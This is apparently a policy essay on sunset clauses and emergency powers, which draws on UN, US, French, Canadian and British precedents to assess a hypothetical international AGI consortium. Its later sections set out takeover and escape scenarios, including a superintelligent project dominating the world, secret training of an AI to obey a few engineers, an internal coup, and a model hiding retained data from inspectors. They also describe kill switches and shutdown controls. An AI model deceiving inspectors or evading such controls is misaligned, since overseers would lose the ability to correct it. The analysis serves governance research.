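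Two recent cases show that the effect of an expiry date depends on which part of a measure the Security Council applies it to. Sanctions on Mali ended in August 2023 because the Council could not agree to renew them, according to the United Nations. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Those sanctions had no end date, so they stayed in force after the panel lost its mandate. A consortium's members should avoid giving it permanent powers under supervision that can expire.

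Caron suggested that a resolution could set an easier voting rule for its own termination. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, examined a related device that she calls a trigger termination, a clause that lets somebody other than the Council end a measure. The clause has to specify who can invoke it, on what grounds, and how long the measure then takes to end. In 1995, for instance, the Council arranged for certain sanctions on the former Yugoslavia to end a set time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed their peace agreement.

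Galbraith thinks such clauses also make a resolution easier to pass, because members worry less about getting stuck with it. Ordinary sunsets have the same effect. This is useful when the emergency is real, but a sunset may also lead governments to grant a power they would otherwise have refused. If they then renew these powers out of habit, more powers could become permanent than without the sunsets.

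### The arithmetic of renewal

A power with a sunset lapses if any renewal fails, so even a small chance of failure at each vote adds up. If each renewal passes with probability p, and the votes are independent, the chance that the power lasts through n renewals is pⁿ.

| Chance of passing each renewal | Survives one | Survives five | Survives ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
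| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% |

Short terms can make a power much more likely to lapse. If each renewal vote has a 90% chance of passing, a power that comes up every year has a 59% chance of surviving five votes, while one that comes up every five years faces a single vote in that time and has a 90% chance. This comparison assumes that legislators take the annual votes as seriously as the five-yearly one, but they may review the power less carefully if they vote on it every year.

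The formula also understates how many powers become permanent if some are much more likely to be renewed than others. If half of all emergency powers had a 99% chance of passing each renewal and the other half had a 50% chance, about 49% would survive five renewals, nearly all of them from the first half. Applying the average rate of 74.5% to every power gives only 23%. The votes would remove the powers that already had strong opponents and keep those that the most powerful members wanted.

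Sunsets also affect how readily governments should declare an emergency. In the earlier calculation, the threshold for declaring one was 10% if the powers were certain to last and 1% if they were certain to lapse. Suppose that only powers surviving five renewals do lasting harm. The threshold is then about 8% if the powers have a 77% chance of surviving that long, and about 4% if they have a 33% chance. Governments could therefore respond to weaker warnings if parliaments took the sunset seriously than if they treated it as a formality.

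### Twenty years of renewals at the Security Council

The Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED) is the expert staff that helps the Council check compliance with Resolution 1373. The Council created it in 2004 with a mandate that ran to the end of 2007, and has renewed that mandate all seven times it was due to expire.

Security Council members disagreed about how long the latest renewal of CTED's mandate should last. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025), the United States, which drafted the text, wanted the mandate to run only until March 2028, while the other fourteen members wanted the usual four years. They settled on about three years, until 5 January 2029, and adopted the resolution unanimously on 29 December 2025. Members had apparently agreed from the start not to change what CTED does.

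CTED has been renewed at all seven votes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the end date means nothing. If the chance of renewal were only 65% each time, CTED would still have about a 5% chance of passing all seven. The record makes low odds unlikely, but seven votes are too few to distinguish a 90% chance from a 99% one. The next vote may also be harder because the United States has asked for deeper cuts to the UN's budget.

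The renewals have produced little reassessment. The Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal*, by a former CTED official, reports that in 2021 the Council told CTED to review the effectiveness of its country visits and recommendations. Four years later, neither the wider UN membership nor the public had seen the result, so governments outside the Council had to judge CTED's value without it.

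Even a veto would end only CTED's visits and reports, since the duties in Resolution 1373 have no end date.

### The disputed end of Resolution 2231

In July 2015 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231 to carry out a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The resolution was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the Council would then stop treating Iran's nuclear programme as a special case.

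The negotiators also had to plan for Iranian cheating. New sanctions would have needed a resolution that Russia or China could veto, so the drafters let any state in the deal notify the Council that it believed another was seriously failing to comply. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions, while Russia and China could no longer use a veto to protect Iran. Galbraith thought the low threshold worth its drawbacks in this case but recommended higher ones in future, because a single state could start the process.

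France, Germany and Britain triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, less than two months before their power to do so expired. On 19 September only four of the fifteen Council members voted to continue sanctions relief, too few for it to pass even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

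Iran, Russia and China said that the three European governments had not followed the deal's dispute procedure and that the sanctions had no legal force. In October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. The Europeans and the United States held that the old resolutions, which have no end date, were back in force. No court can settle the question for every state. A consortium's members could likewise disagree about whether an emergency power had lapsed.

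### Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its plan, is a more encouraging case. Its founders signed an interim agreement in 1964, when the United States was far ahead in the technology. Comsat, an American company, managed the system and held about 61% of the shares and votes. The agreement required governments to work out permanent arrangements within a few years.

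Negotiations began in Washington in 1969 and ended in 1971, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. No member could now cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board, so the United States gave up its majority.

This success is a limited precedent. Governments had hoped to have the new arrangements in force by the start of 1970, but they took effect three years late. The interim agreement continued in the meantime because it had no fixed end date. It created a duty to renegotiate more than a sunset, and the strongest member could have gained by stalling. The United States also had reasons to compromise, because it wanted a worldwide network, which needed ground stations in other countries, and European governments could threaten to build their own satellites.

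Forethought's plan for an AGI project is also provisional. *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that designing a good government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better later, after more thought and with AGI's help. Putting off the design is sensible if the members still need one another at the deadline, but if the project has become as powerful as Forethought fears, its dominant members might not need the others.

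### What happened to national emergency powers

National legislatures have used sunsets far more often than the Security Council, and with mixed results.

| Power | First end date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act, 16 surveillance provisions | End of 2005 | 14 became permanent in March 2006; the other 2 lapsed in March 2020 |
| Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | End of 2012 | Congress renewed it until 2026; it lapsed on 12 June 2026 |
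| France's 2017 security law, four main measures | End of 2020 | Extended to July 2021, then made permanent |
| Canada's 2001 preventive arrests and investigative hearings | Early 2007 | Lapsed; restored in 2013 |
| UK Coronavirus Act, temporary powers | March 2022 | Most ended on time or earlier |
| US national emergencies | One year after each declaration | Presidents have renewed some for decades |

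The PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, is the best-known example of a sunset that mostly failed. But a deadline helped reformers change Section 215, one of the two provisions that kept an end date. The section let the government obtain business records, and in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that officials had used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When it came up for renewal in 2015, it lapsed for a day before Congress restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection. Without the deadline, the intelligence agencies would not have needed a vote to keep the power, and reformers would have had to win one over the agencies' opposition.

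The two provisions lapsed again on 15 March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on changes. Congress has not brought them back, but the government can still use them in investigations that began before that date.

### Section 702 after its deadline

Section 702 let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Its expiry in 2026 is the clearest recent test of a sunset on a power a government says it cannot do without. Officials say more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected this way (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

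The surveillance powers in Section 702 were due to end in April. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reported that Republican leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal, then an 18-month one that Trump had demanded. Congress instead extended the powers to 30 April. On that day the House voted 261 to 111 to extend them for another six weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Another attempt to extend them failed in June, with members of both parties opposed, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

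Democrats blocked the last renewals partly over privacy. They also wanted to make Trump drop William Pulte, his pick for acting head of the intelligence community, according to The Washington Times (2026). A sunset gives legislators leverage they can use for unrelated purposes. In an epidemic, a member could similarly threaten to let the consortium's powers lapse over a trade dispute.

The collection did not stop either. A court approves the programme for a year at a time, and reportedly did so in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in effect until they expire, so companies still have to hand over data. An earlier surveillance law, the Protect America Act of 2007, had a similar clause, and in 2008 a court held that orders issued under that law remained in effect after the law expired. The Brennan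 Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection under Section 702 can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Supporters used the extra time to seek ways to restore the power. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators had asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reported a plan to do this through the annual defence bill before a new Congress met. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the power, warned that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan, which was still undecided in mid-November.

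The deadlines may have restrained the agencies even while Congress kept renewing the power. When Congress extended Section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law the FBI's internal rules for searching the data. The FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law cannot explain all of the fall, because much of it came earlier, but the agencies knew throughout that they would soon need Congress to vote for renewal.

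### France, Canada, Britain and the American presidency

An emergency can formally end while its powers move into ordinary law, as happened in France. The government declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. It ended on 1 November 2017, but a law passed two days earlier had made weaker versions of its main powers available in normal times. For example, the police could search homes with a judge's approval, and officials could restrict suspects' movements without a conviction. Parliament put an end date on the most controversial measures, postponed it once during the pandemic and removed it in July 2021.

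In Canada, a sunset clause ended two counterterrorism powers, but only for six years. A 2001 law had allowed the police to arrest people to prevent terrorist acts and the courts to compel witnesses to testify in terrorism investigations. The police had hardly used either power when the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewal in February 2007. Many of the votes against renewal came from the Liberals, who had introduced the powers while in government. A Conservative majority brought both back in April 2013, with a new five-year limit, in the same week that the police arrested two men over a plot to derail a passenger train. The lapse had not made it any harder for a later parliament to restore the powers.

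Britain's Coronavirus Act came closest to doing what its drafters promised. Parliament passed it in March 2020 with a two-year limit and a vote in the House of Commons every six months. Ministers gave up some powers early, and most of the rest ended on schedule, though parliament kept a few useful changes, such as wider use of remote court hearings. But ministers imposed the lockdowns in England mainly under a 1984 public health law, which has no end date and which they could use again in the next epidemic. The Coronavirus Act's expiry therefore removed less of their power than it seemed to.

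A national emergency in the United States ends on its anniversary unless the president renews it, which the president can do alone. The emergency Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis was still in force in 2025, more than four decades after the hostages came home. Many of these emergencies mainly provide a legal basis for sanctions, so their continuation does not mean that the country is under martial law.

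The US Congress used to be able to end a national emergency without the president's agreement. A 1983 Supreme Court decision invalidated that mechanism, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed to override him. This is a national example of the reverse veto, in which a veto keeps a measure in force. The procedure works when the president does not resist, as in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency.

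### How often sunsets end a power

These cases are a poor sample. Most concern terrorism, all come from rich democracies, and lawyers write more about temporary powers that became permanent than about those that expired. There appears to be no worldwide count of emergency sunsets and their outcomes, so any estimate of how often they hold would be a guess.

Studies of sunset provisions in counter-terrorism laws are fairly discouraging. Emily Berman, in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), argued that American sunsets had largely failed to prompt the careful reconsideration they were meant to. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams reached a similar view of Australia in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012). In 2003 Australia gave its domestic intelligence agency a power to detain people for questioning, which was due to expire after three years. Parliament kept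 extending the power until 2020, when it abolished it without the agency ever having used it.

After bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974, the British parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in two days. Parliament kept the temporary provisions in force, in several versions, until a permanent law replaced them in 2001.

Sunset clauses outside security policy end more of the bodies they cover, though still a minority. Since 1977 Texas has set dates on which most of its state agencies will close unless the legislature renews them. In several hundred reviews, legislators have abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more. These agencies license barbers or run small programmes, so closing one alarms few voters. Texas also pays a permanent staff to examine each agency before the vote, whereas the Security Council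 published no comparable review of CTED.

Many of the Covid-19 emergencies that governments ended had rested on laws that required regular renewal, which suggests that sunset provisions may have helped end them. But vaccines had also made the disease less dangerous and people were tired of restrictions, so governments might have ended the emergencies at about the same time without those provisions.

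Sunsets usually seem to hold when the public can see that the danger has passed. People can see an epidemic end as infections fall and hospitals empty, but nobody can show that the threat of terrorism is over. If so, the consortium's sunset would have a fair chance after a natural epidemic. An engineered virus whose makers were still free, or a rogue AI that might have left copies of itself, would be more like terrorism, and the consortium's supporters could make the same case for renewal every year.

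### What an expired power leaves behind

A sunset works best on powers that depend on other people's obedience. Suppose the consortium's authority to give orders to vaccine factories expires. Factory managers could then ignore its instructions, and courts and police would have no legal reason to enforce them.

Entering computer networks is different. Imagine that twelve governments let the consortium into their hospitals' networks for six months to stop a cyberattack. On the day the permission ends, the consortium may still have:

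- passwords, and monitoring software that still runs on the hospitals' machines;
- copies of activity logs and patient records;
- a map of every weakness it found;
- a model that it trained on all of this.

None of these stops working when the powers legally expire. Hospitals can change passwords and remove software if they know where it all is, but the consortium's staff may be the only people who do. Section 702 raised an easier version of this problem. When the law lapsed, it did not require the agencies to delete what they had already collected.

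The model is the hardest item to deal with because deleting the patient records does not remove what it learned from them. The only sure way to remove that learning is to retrain the model from a point before it saw the records. Retraining would be expensive and might erase the defences the model learned during the attack. The hospitals themselves might object.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. A charter could likewise require the consortium to delete the models and data it produced under an emergency power, and give up the access it gained, when that power expires. But Everalbum was a small company subject to one country's laws. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few ordinary disks, so an inspector who watches the consortium erase one copy can't be sure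 that no others exist.

Renewal votes would also lose some of their force. In Congress, supporters of Section 702 needed votes because telephone and internet companies would eventually stop handing over data without a legal order. If the consortium already had its own access to the networks, it could continue without its members' votes, though not lawfully. Forethought makes the same point about an AGI project far ahead of everyone else. The project might hand power back, for instance by giving the model weights to political leaders, "but that would be the project's choice".

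## What would make the powers irreversible, and what could prevent it

A power is irreversible only if the governments subject to it could not end it even if they agreed to try. The argument's fifth premise needs irreversibility in this strict sense. A long history of renewals is not enough to establish it, since a power can last for decades because nobody who could end it wants to badly enough.

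One way to test whether a power is reversible is to suppose that most of the world's governments decide today to end it. The power is reversible if they can end it with less harm than it causes. It is irreversible in practice if they can end it only by doing ruinous harm, for instance by bombing the data centres that run their own hospitals. It is irreversible outright if they would fail no matter how much harm they were willing to accept. The result can change over time, because governments might be able to end a power easily in its first year but not in its tenth.

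By this test, Resolution 1373 is still reversible after twenty-five years. Governments fund it and carry it out themselves, so it would have little effect if most of them stopped.

African governments once threatened to stop observing a UN Security Council measure. In 1992 the Council banned flights to and from Libya to make it hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity decided that its members would stop observing the ban in September unless Britain and the United States agreed to a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments agreed to a trial in the Netherlands.

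### Four ways to take power back

Governments can take power back from an international organisation by refusing to pay for it, leaving it, building a rival or using force. A consortium with advanced AI might escape each of these, though probably not all at once.

Refusing to pay gives members leverage over most organisations because those organisations have little other income and have to pay their staff. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A consortium that owned such a system could sell the system's labour to the whole world and would need few staff of its own. Its members would be receiving profits, so they would have no payments to withhold. They would have the most influence before AGI, when the consortium would need their money for enormous training runs.

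A member's departure hurts the consortium only if the consortium needs what that member provided. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands' departure would matter more than most. Even then, the consortium could keep using its existing chips for years. A government that left might lose access to the best models and chips, and it would still be vulnerable if the consortium could enter its computer networks.

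A rival to the consortium would take time to build. Forethought suggests that democracies outside the United States could threaten to create an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European rival to American aircraft makers. Airbus was founded in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. A rival AI developer might need much less time, but if the consortium's ban on large training runs had held, the rival would start far behind and would have to break the ban to begin.

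Force is the last resort. Forethought imagines that some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war to stop the United States from building AGI alone. Data centres are large and cannot move, so they are easy targets as long as the attackers have stronger armed forces. The threat would be weaker if the consortium spread its computers across many countries, and weaker still if its AI could design and run better defences.

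A catastrophe would make all four methods riskier to use. A government that cut off the consortium's money or electricity during an epidemic might also cut off its own supply of vaccine. The risk would fall again after the epidemic, unless hospitals and power grids had come to rely on the consortium's models by then.

### Forethought's argument for a de facto world government

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world.

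1. **Control of the AI.** Assuming that developers can make AGI follow instructions reliably, someone has to decide whose instructions it follows. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, including when the AI's written principles are unclear or need changing. The board would then control the AGI and any later systems that the project built.
2. **A decisive advantage.** AGI could do AI research, and each improvement could speed up the next, a process known as an intelligence explosion. If the explosion were large enough, it would soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Unless others acted quickly, the project would be so far ahead that it could dominate the world.
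3. **Government in practice.** The project could then decide what happened to everyone else, whatever its charter allowed.

Forethought suggests that a project with superintelligence might, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It calls these possibilities speculative but plausible.

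The argument depends on how fast AI improves during an intelligence explosion, how long the rapid improvement continues, and how far the project can get without relying on anyone outside it, such as a foreign chipmaker. Forethought does not know the answer to any of these questions, but thinks the evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is extreme in all three ways.

A lag that is tolerable now could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that the best open models are four to seven months behind the leaders. If the efficiency of algorithms doubled each year, a leader's algorithms would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as efficient as those of a rival that far behind. One of Forethought's examples is a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency within a year. If that improvement came at a steady pace, the leader's algorithms would be about 46 times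 as efficient as those of a rival four months behind, and about 825 times as efficient if the rival were seven months behind.

Concentration looks like the weakest part of the argument. Even a superintelligence would need factories to build an army, and factories need land, metal and electricity. Other governments would probably notice, and they might have months to act. But a superintelligence might get its way by persuasion or by hacking existing weapons, both of which would need much less construction.

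A board may have legal authority over an AI without being able to check what the engineers have trained it to do. If a few engineers secretly trained it to obey them, the project might still dominate the world, but its member governments would not be in charge. Forethought's draft treaty says the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person, a sensible rule that would be hard to verify.

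### Why Forethought still prefers a coalition

A consortium would be harder for outsiders to restrain than a company. In Forethought's analysis, a company is the least likely of the three kinds of project to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A project run by one government has no higher authority over it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got access to the model. A multilateral project would have more military power behind it, might include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer adversaries.

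Forethought nevertheless favours a multilateral project because it worries most about autocracy. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it from inside the project. A company's AI, by contrast, might answer only to the company's chief executive or largest shareholders.

Forethought would limit control to a coalition of democracies. The United States would probably refuse to share power with the whole world, and might go ahead alone if pressed to do so. A coalition would also achieve most of the gain in representation, since going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a 100-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion is only about a tenfold one. Support for authoritarian rule is also lower in the countries most likely to join, where 31% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 64%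 in a survey of 24 countries.

The argument about representation is the least convincing. The ratios measure how many people have a voice, but billions would still live under a government they could not vote for. India and Egypt made a similar complaint about the Security Council in 2004, and the Council had much less power over them than a project with superintelligence would have. The survey is only modestly reassuring, because almost a third of people in the likely member countries approved of authoritarian rule.

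Forethought recognises that outsiders might steal the model, take risks with safety to catch up, or attack the project before it became too strong. It therefore wants the project to offer them major benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. But if the project could dominate everyone else, outsiders could not enforce those assurances. The assurances would be credible only if the project's own members could restrain it.

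A regime that dominates the world could still lose power later. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social change among the things that have made past institutions unstable. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and AI systems do not grow old. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that advanced AI would make much better predictions, so rulers would be less likely to lose power by mistake. These are reasons to think that a regime with AGI could last much longer than any before it, but they are untested because no such regime exists.

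### Whether the catastrophe is necessary

According to Forethought's argument, a consortium's capability would be enough to make it a world government, even without a pandemic or a cyberattack. A catastrophe would at most provide an opportunity. The consortium could gain irreversible power without anyone declaring an emergency or granting it new rights.

After a large, fast and concentrated intelligence explosion, a consortium could dominate its members even if all its emergency powers had lapsed on time. This possibility weakens the case for relying on rules about emergencies. The important decisions would be who controlled the AI and how quickly to improve it, and the founders would have to make them in calm times.

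A catastrophe would matter most if the consortium had a large but not decisive lead. Suppose it still depended on outside chipmakers and its members could still shut down its computers. During an epidemic, ministers might approve a much larger training run, connect the model to every hospital, and suspend the shutdown controls so that nobody could interrupt the search for a vaccine. Each decision might save lives, but together they could leave governments unable to restrain the consortium.

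### The case for strong global authority

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the world might need an authority that governments could not easily resist. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

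Nuclear weapons turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and a few people who wanted to destroy cities could have done so.

The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

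- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things;
- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are involved;
- people and states have very different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

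Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use a weapon as easy to make as his imaginary bomb. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss at least eight, so governments would need almost perfect surveillance. If the weapon were a virus that could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its people would endanger all the others.

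Governments might also need the surveillance system before they knew about the danger. Bostrom points out that they failed to remove the threat of nuclear war in decades of trying, although everyone accepted that it was real. After a discovery that let anyone cause mass destruction, they might have only days or hours to respond. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but warns that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of control that a bad ruler would only have to switch on.

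Bostrom's argument makes irreversibility look less like a defect, because if governments could leave the global authority, a person who wanted to build the weapon could move to a country that had left. But an authority that nobody can leave is also what he calls a single point of failure. If a bad ideology or a narrow interest captured it, the authority might never allow anyone to try a better system.

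Whether to create a global authority depends partly on how bad permanent misrule would be. Suppose there is a 10% chance of devastation without an authority. With one, the chance falls to 2%, but there is a 5% chance that somebody captures the authority and misuses it forever. If capture is m times as bad as devastation, the expected harm is 0.10 without the authority and 0.02 + 0.05m with it, so the authority is better only if m is less than 1.6. If governments could reverse half of the captures without weakening the protection, that limit would rise to 3.2. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why someone who accepts Bostrom's hypothesis should still want governments to be able to take power back.

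The hypothesis also supports a narrower authority than a world government. Bostrom says this authority need only prevent devastation, not make states cooperate on other matters. Some risks might not require a global authority at all. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make all synthetic DNA, so that nobody else needed a DNA synthesis machine. The hypothesis does not favour a consortium in particular, since one dominant superpower could also impose the necessary rules. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of strong global authority would outweigh its dangers.

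### Supplying the remedy without taking command

The founders could bar the consortium from giving orders in an emergency and require it to hand its remedies to governments. In an epidemic, it would publish the vaccine's design and the test results, and national authorities would run the factories and clinics. In a cyberattack, it would send a fix to the software's maintainers, who would check it and distribute it.

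This rule delays action for as long as governments take to decide. That delay is usually acceptable in an epidemic, but a fast-copying rogue AI would leave time to respond only if network operators had standing orders to disconnect machines when the consortium warned them.

The rule could fail if governments could not understand what they were installing. For example, a software fix might contain a hidden way back into the network. The charter should require the consortium to supply the full code and leave time for outside engineers to check it. The consortium could also regain command over governments by supplying its remedies only to those that did as it asked. A duty to supply every affected country on the same terms would help, if the members were willing to enforce it against themselves.

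### Keeping a second source of capability

A second independent developer would give governments an alternative, as GLM-5.2 gave Hugging Face in 2026. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear overall whether a single project would be better than several, but its tentative guess is that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power.

The comparison is close because a single project has advantages. Western developers would no longer race one another, though China might speed up in response. Fewer systems would need protection from theft, but Forethought notes that a single project might also provoke larger and earlier attacks. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which describes itself as deliberately one-sided against centralisation, concedes that several developers may find it harder to maintain high safety standards.

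A second developer would not slow the response to an emergency and might speed it up, since two teams could try different remedies. But it would slow development before the emergency. If the computing power used for training were growing fourfold each year, splitting a fixed budget equally between two laboratories would put each about six months behind where a single laboratory would have been. Governments would also have to stop the two from racing each other.

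Keeping two separate laboratories might not work as a safeguard. They could share the same blind spots if they used the same methods and data. Ministers might merge them during a catastrophe to get a remedy sooner, and never separate them. In a very fast intelligence explosion, even a small lead could grow until only one laboratory mattered. Keeping an older model outside the consortium's control would be cheaper than running a second laboratory, and the model might be good enough to check the consortium's claims even if it could not produce equally good remedies.

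### Halting controls in the members' hands

The kill switches and the divided model in Forethought's plan are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres on its soil once they have produced AGI. Both are also among the few safeguards that could still work if the consortium ignored its charter.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes more detailed controls. It draws on expert interviews and assumes that the US government runs the project. The paper doesn't cover concentration of power, so its controls mainly protect against unsafe AI, but a consortium could adapt several of them.

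Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. A designated colleague would carry out the order and have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt would have about an hour to justify it to the project's auditors and risk team. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any line worker can pull a cord to stop production.

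The controls could do harm in an emergency, since a halt during an epidemic could delay a vaccine. If each of nine founding governments had an independent 5% chance in a given year of using its switch for reasons of its own, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. The charter could limit the harm by letting a single government stop the system for an hour and requiring more of them to agree to a longer stop. It should also distinguish between halting the training of a new model, which can usually wait, and switching off a model that doctors are already using.

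The divided model raises the opposite problem, because at least six of the nine founders must cooperate to use it. If each had an 80% chance of being reachable and willing within an hour, and they decided independently, the chance of getting at least six would be about 91%. That is tolerable, but once the founders unlocked the model, whoever controlled the data centre might be able to copy it in usable form.

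Security and outside control also conflict. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the data centres to have no connection to outside networks, so that nobody can steal the model remotely. The American president could not then press a remote switch and would have to give the order to someone in the building. The leaders of the other eight founders would need either a connection that an attacker might exploit or their own people on site, whom the host government could remove.

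A shutdown switch is also useless if the governments holding it are afraid to use it. If the consortium's AI ran the power grid, they might hesitate because turning the AI off could kill people. Miotti and Wasil propose shutdown drills. If members included hospitals and power companies in these drills, they would learn which of those services could not manage without the AI and could keep backups for them.

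Hastings-Woodhouse wants a plan for an "internal coup", in which a small group inside the project uses its AI to seize power. Stopping one might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. A national project could call on its country's army, but a consortium has no army, so the soldiers would probably come from the country hosting the data centre. In Forethought's plan, that country would often be the United States, the member the kill switches are meant to restrain.

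### Removing emergency access and data

The consortium's emergency access is easier to revoke, and its data easier to delete, if members limit both from the start. A hospital could give the consortium temporary passwords that the hospital itself could cancel. The consortium's software could run on a health ministry's machines, and patient records could stay there. Bostrom describes a similar approach to surveillance, in which several independent parties must give permission before a system operates and each official sees only the information needed for a decision.

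Such an arrangement might take hours or days if hospitals had to set it up during an attack, but very little time if they had prepared it beforehand. It would work best for an epidemic, in which the consortium might need the results of an analysis more than the records. A cyberattack might have broken the hospital's own password system.

Inspectors could not be sure that the consortium had kept no copies of hospital data, but they could compare its records with each hospital's log of the data it had sent. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, like those the United States created to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescues of 2008. The inspector would need people and tools from outside the consortium, because the consortium's models might hide data they had kept. Some governments might also prefer the consortium to keep the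 data in case the danger returned.

### Liability and inquiry

An inquiry takes almost no time during the emergency if staff keep records as they work. Personal liability can cause more delay, because officials who fear a lawsuit may hesitate. Members could reduce this hesitation by having the consortium compensate people for most mistakes and reserving personal penalties for recklessness, concealment or deliberate abuse.

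International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so those courts could not hold the consortium liable unless its charter waived that immunity. In October 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. Victims sued the UN in New York, but an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. The Secretary-General apologised for the UN's role that December. A consortium could use the same defence even if it caused far more deaths.

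Inquiries can also fail because the people judging an emergency measure share responsibility for it. Ministers who voted for the measure might not want anyone to examine it closely. Members could give a minority of governments the right to start an inquiry and let people outside the consortium bring complaints.

### If the rules give way

All these safeguards face the objection that governments will ignore them in a real catastrophe. If millions of people were dying, few ministers would let a clause in the charter stop the only organisation that could help. The rules might then restrain the consortium only when it was least dangerous.

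In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross accepts that officials will break the law in extreme emergencies. He thinks it is naive or hypocritical to insist that ordinary rules always apply, because governments will do what they think necessary anyway. He thinks the other common response, stretching the law to fit the emergency, is dangerous because the changes outlast the crisis and spread into ordinary law.

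Gross proposes the Extra-Legal Measures model, under which an official may break the law to avert a great danger but must openly admit it. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve the act or punish the official. Approval might be a law granting immunity, and punishment could be dismissal, a lawsuit or prison. Breaking the law remains risky because the official cannot know the decision in advance.

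The model separates two easily confused questions: which choice would do the most good in the circumstances, and whether every available choice involves a serious moral wrong. An official who tortures a prisoner to find a bomb might save thousands of lives and still have done something wrong, and the public may demand that the official answer for it.

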